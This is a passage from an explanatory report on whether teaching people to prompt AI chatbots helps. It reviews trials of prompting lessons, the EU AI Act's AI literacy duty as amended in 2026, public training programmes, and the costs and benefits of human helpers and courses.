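A law could make developers pay for the harm, as with the saw. But the outcome of a dispute over Owen's letter would depend on what he wanted, and his five words are the only record of that. Developers might also respond by raising prices or dropping the languages in which their systems make the most mistakes.

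### Teaching people to ask

The best evidence on whether prompting lessons have lasting effects comes from a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, randomly assigned the 1,024 students to four kinds of instruction on using chatbots to learn, and 431 completed every stage. The researchers described a classmate stuck on a programming problem and asked students to write a prompt that would help the classmate understand it instead of just getting the answer. They scored the prompts on six components, such as describing the problem, stating the learner's level and telling the chatbot what not to reveal. Before the instruction, the average score was about 24 percent.

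| Instruction | Median time | Gain straight afterwards | Gain six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
| Comics showing good prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing each part of a prompt from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing each part, then writing it with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

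The gains lasted, but the three longer lessons lost more than half of their effect. The change of test may explain some of the loss, since students wrote the earlier prompts at home with access to chatbots and the last one by hand in the final exam, on a topic the course hadn't covered. Most of the lasting benefit came quickly, with three minutes of comics bringing 15 points and the 37-minute lesson only 9 more. Every group received some instruction, so the trial can't show how much students would have improved with none.

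The scores measure how well a prompt matched the researchers' list, not whether it got a better result. After six weeks, no group had got detectably better at describing the problem or saying what the difficulty was, the two components closest to what Owen leaves out, though more than half of the students' first prompts had already covered these. Final exam marks didn't differ significantly between the groups. Gains didn't vary reliably with students' confidence in their programming either, so there is no sign that the lessons helped the least skilled most.

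Exam marks are a demanding test, though, because better work with AI doesn't always carry over to work without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. Those who could use an early OpenAI coding model did much better during training, but no better than the others on a test without it straight afterwards. Someone who uses AI to write a repair letter doesn't need to be able to write one without it.

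*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) tested whether a 45-minute prompting lesson helped engineering students write prompts that worked, compared with an equally long lesson on reading code. Before and after the lesson, each of the 55 students tried to get a model to write eight small programs, working only from examples of inputs and outputs. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and 1.1 after the code-reading lesson. The difference is less than one extra program out of eight and could be due to chance. The study did not test the students again later.

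Confidence in prompting rose far more, by 35.4 points after the prompting lesson and 21.9 after the lesson on reading code. The code-reading group became much more confident while hardly improving. This is a reason to discount trials that rely on self-ratings. In one such trial, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who role-played a model's training rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did.

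Training can also help by getting more people to use AI. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam in spotting legal issues, with no AI, optional AI, or optional AI after about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, training raised use from 26 to 41 percent and marks by about a third of a letter grade. Access without training didn't improve marks. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use AI, though the margins of error are wide. If it worked only that way, each additional user would have gained about 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. That seems too large, so the true effect is probably smaller, or the training also helped students who would have used AI anyway.

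The one trial in which the weakest participants clearly gained most doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from access to ChatGPT. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 192 Chinese doctors answered questions on childhood asthma and then received five minutes of training. Half learned to use ChatGPT, and the others learned to search medical literature. Both groups then answered again, the first with ChatGPT and the second with ordinary internet searches. Scores in the ChatGPT group rose by about 20 points out of 100, to 72, while the others averaged 50. Doctors from the hospitals with the lowest initial scores improved most. Two weeks later, 62 percent of the ChatGPT group were using ChatGPT, compared with 4 percent of the others, but the researchers didn't test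 whether the doctors had become better at asking it questions.

Students and doctors took these lessons. People who struggle to write a paragraph might gain more from them because they have more to learn, or less because the lessons require reading and writing.

### What European law requires

The European Union has made some training a legal duty. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. It originally required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

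In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would have replaced the AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament's summary of its own amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, shows that members wanted to keep a duty and also wanted the Commission and national governments to support AI literacy in the wider population.

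The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and keeps a weaker duty. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, taking into account what people already know and where they will use the system. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission and national governments must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller ones.

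*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this one as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the shift, since the earlier wording, "to their best extent", never required a guarantee. But an employer could now comply by running a course that teaches its staff very little, as long as the course is a genuine measure to support their AI literacy.

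The duty does little for most people who struggle to explain what they want, because it covers only staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf. A housing charity in Dublin, for example, has to support its advisers but not the tenants who use its chatbot. The final article omits the Parliament's provision for the wider population. AI literacy is also broader than prompting, so a course on risks and confidential data might satisfy the duty even if nobody practised writing a request.

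The US Department of Labor has chosen a voluntary framework. Effective prompting is one of its five content areas, according to *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, an article from AEI, a think tank that favours education over regulation.

### Public programmes and human helpers

Governments have trained many people but have published much less about what those people learned. The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia* (2026) reports that Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through a national online network. Romania has retrained nearly 83,000 teachers, almost half of its working teachers, through a digital teaching programme. The World Bank gives no results for either programme, and warns that teacher training in AI is uneven and often more theoretical than practical.

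A smaller programme in Brazil deals more directly with the problem of specification. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course at the Federal District's school of government that teaches public servants to set up reusable assistants on commercial chatbots, including free versions. In one example, the assistant answered from legal texts that staff had already loaded, so nobody had to supply them again. The paper claims only that productivity gains accompanied the method in two government cases, and two cases can't show that the course caused them.

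Bulgaria's government helps to fund INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that built BgGPT, a chatbot for Bulgarian. The World Bank says BgGPT removes the English-language barrier for local learners, but gives no figures on how good its answers are or how much effort it saves. A fair test would compare it with the best general chatbots in Bulgarian, since these now answer exam questions nearly as well in many languages as in English. Public money may do more good in languages that those chatbots still handle badly. A £5 million project costs 50p per speaker for a language with 10 million speakers and £50 for one with 100,000, so companies are least likely to pay for languages with few speakers.

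Many people already get help from someone they know. Anyogu and McEvoy's *Ensuring AI literacy for all* describes a school student who arrives at university familiar with AI because a parent uses it at work and talks about it over dinner. In a scenario from their workshop in Edinburgh, one student's cousin has shown her how to use a chatbot's study mode. Another student, who has two children and a job, starts the same assignment after a shift and isn't sure whether the university allows AI. The students are invented, but they illustrate how informal help can widen a gap when only some people have knowledgeable relatives.

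A librarian or caseworker could do for the second student what the cousin did for the first. For Owen, a housing adviser could ask whether he pays rent to the council, notice that he has young children, write the prompt and catch the false deadline. She knows about both housing and prompting, so he doesn't have to learn either. Similarly, the Chinese doctors could use their knowledge of asthma to judge ChatGPT's answers.

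But the adviser has to be paid for the time she spends with every tenant. At £21 an hour, 20 minutes with Owen costs £7, which is little to spend on preventing an eviction but a lot for a birthday poem. Owen also has to tell a stranger about his finances, and the adviser may replace his idea of a good letter with her own. There seem to be no controlled trials in which librarians or caseworkers asked AI systems on people's behalf, so nobody knows how much better the results would be.

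### Are prompting courses worth the money?

Much of what a prompting course teaches may soon be out of date, because wording already matters less than it did and different habits may work better with each new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* contrasts fixed training and prompt templates with the skill people develop through use and rapid feedback, which they can adapt as models change. If Lokshin is right that domain knowledge matters more, a course on tenancy law would help Owen more than a course on prompts. Systems that ask good questions or accept speech could also reduce the need for training.

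Another objection is that courses take time and, like standing instructions, are worthwhile mainly for frequent users. If an hour-long course saves someone one minute a week, they need 60 weeks to make up the hour.

The reply is that a good course teaches very little about wording. In Tran and colleagues' lesson, students used a template to describe the input, the output and how to get from one to the other, with an example. Any system or human colleague would need the same information. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short school workshop improved how pupils managed a chatbot during a science task two days later. As part of the test, pupils decided whether to accept a suggested prompt, which checked whether they noticed missing information. They were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Still, the ability to notice missing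 information should remain useful as models change.

Lessons can also be much shorter than an hour. The comics in Toronto took three minutes, so a student who saved one minute a week would recover that time in three weeks. Some help needs no lesson, such as a checklist or the map of topics that Anand and Idan gave beginners.

Imas adds in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that controlled studies in which everyone has to use AI, usually after some training, tend to find that less experienced workers gain most. This supports training only in part, because the studies also remove the choice of whether to use AI and usually supply the task. A better test for people outside work is under way in Switzerland. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), researchers are randomly assigning whole schools to a brief AI training for pupils applying for apprenticeships. They will look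 at the pupils' applications, mock interview performance and what they do after leaving school. The trial runs until the end of 2028, when the models the pupils learned on will be nearly three years old.
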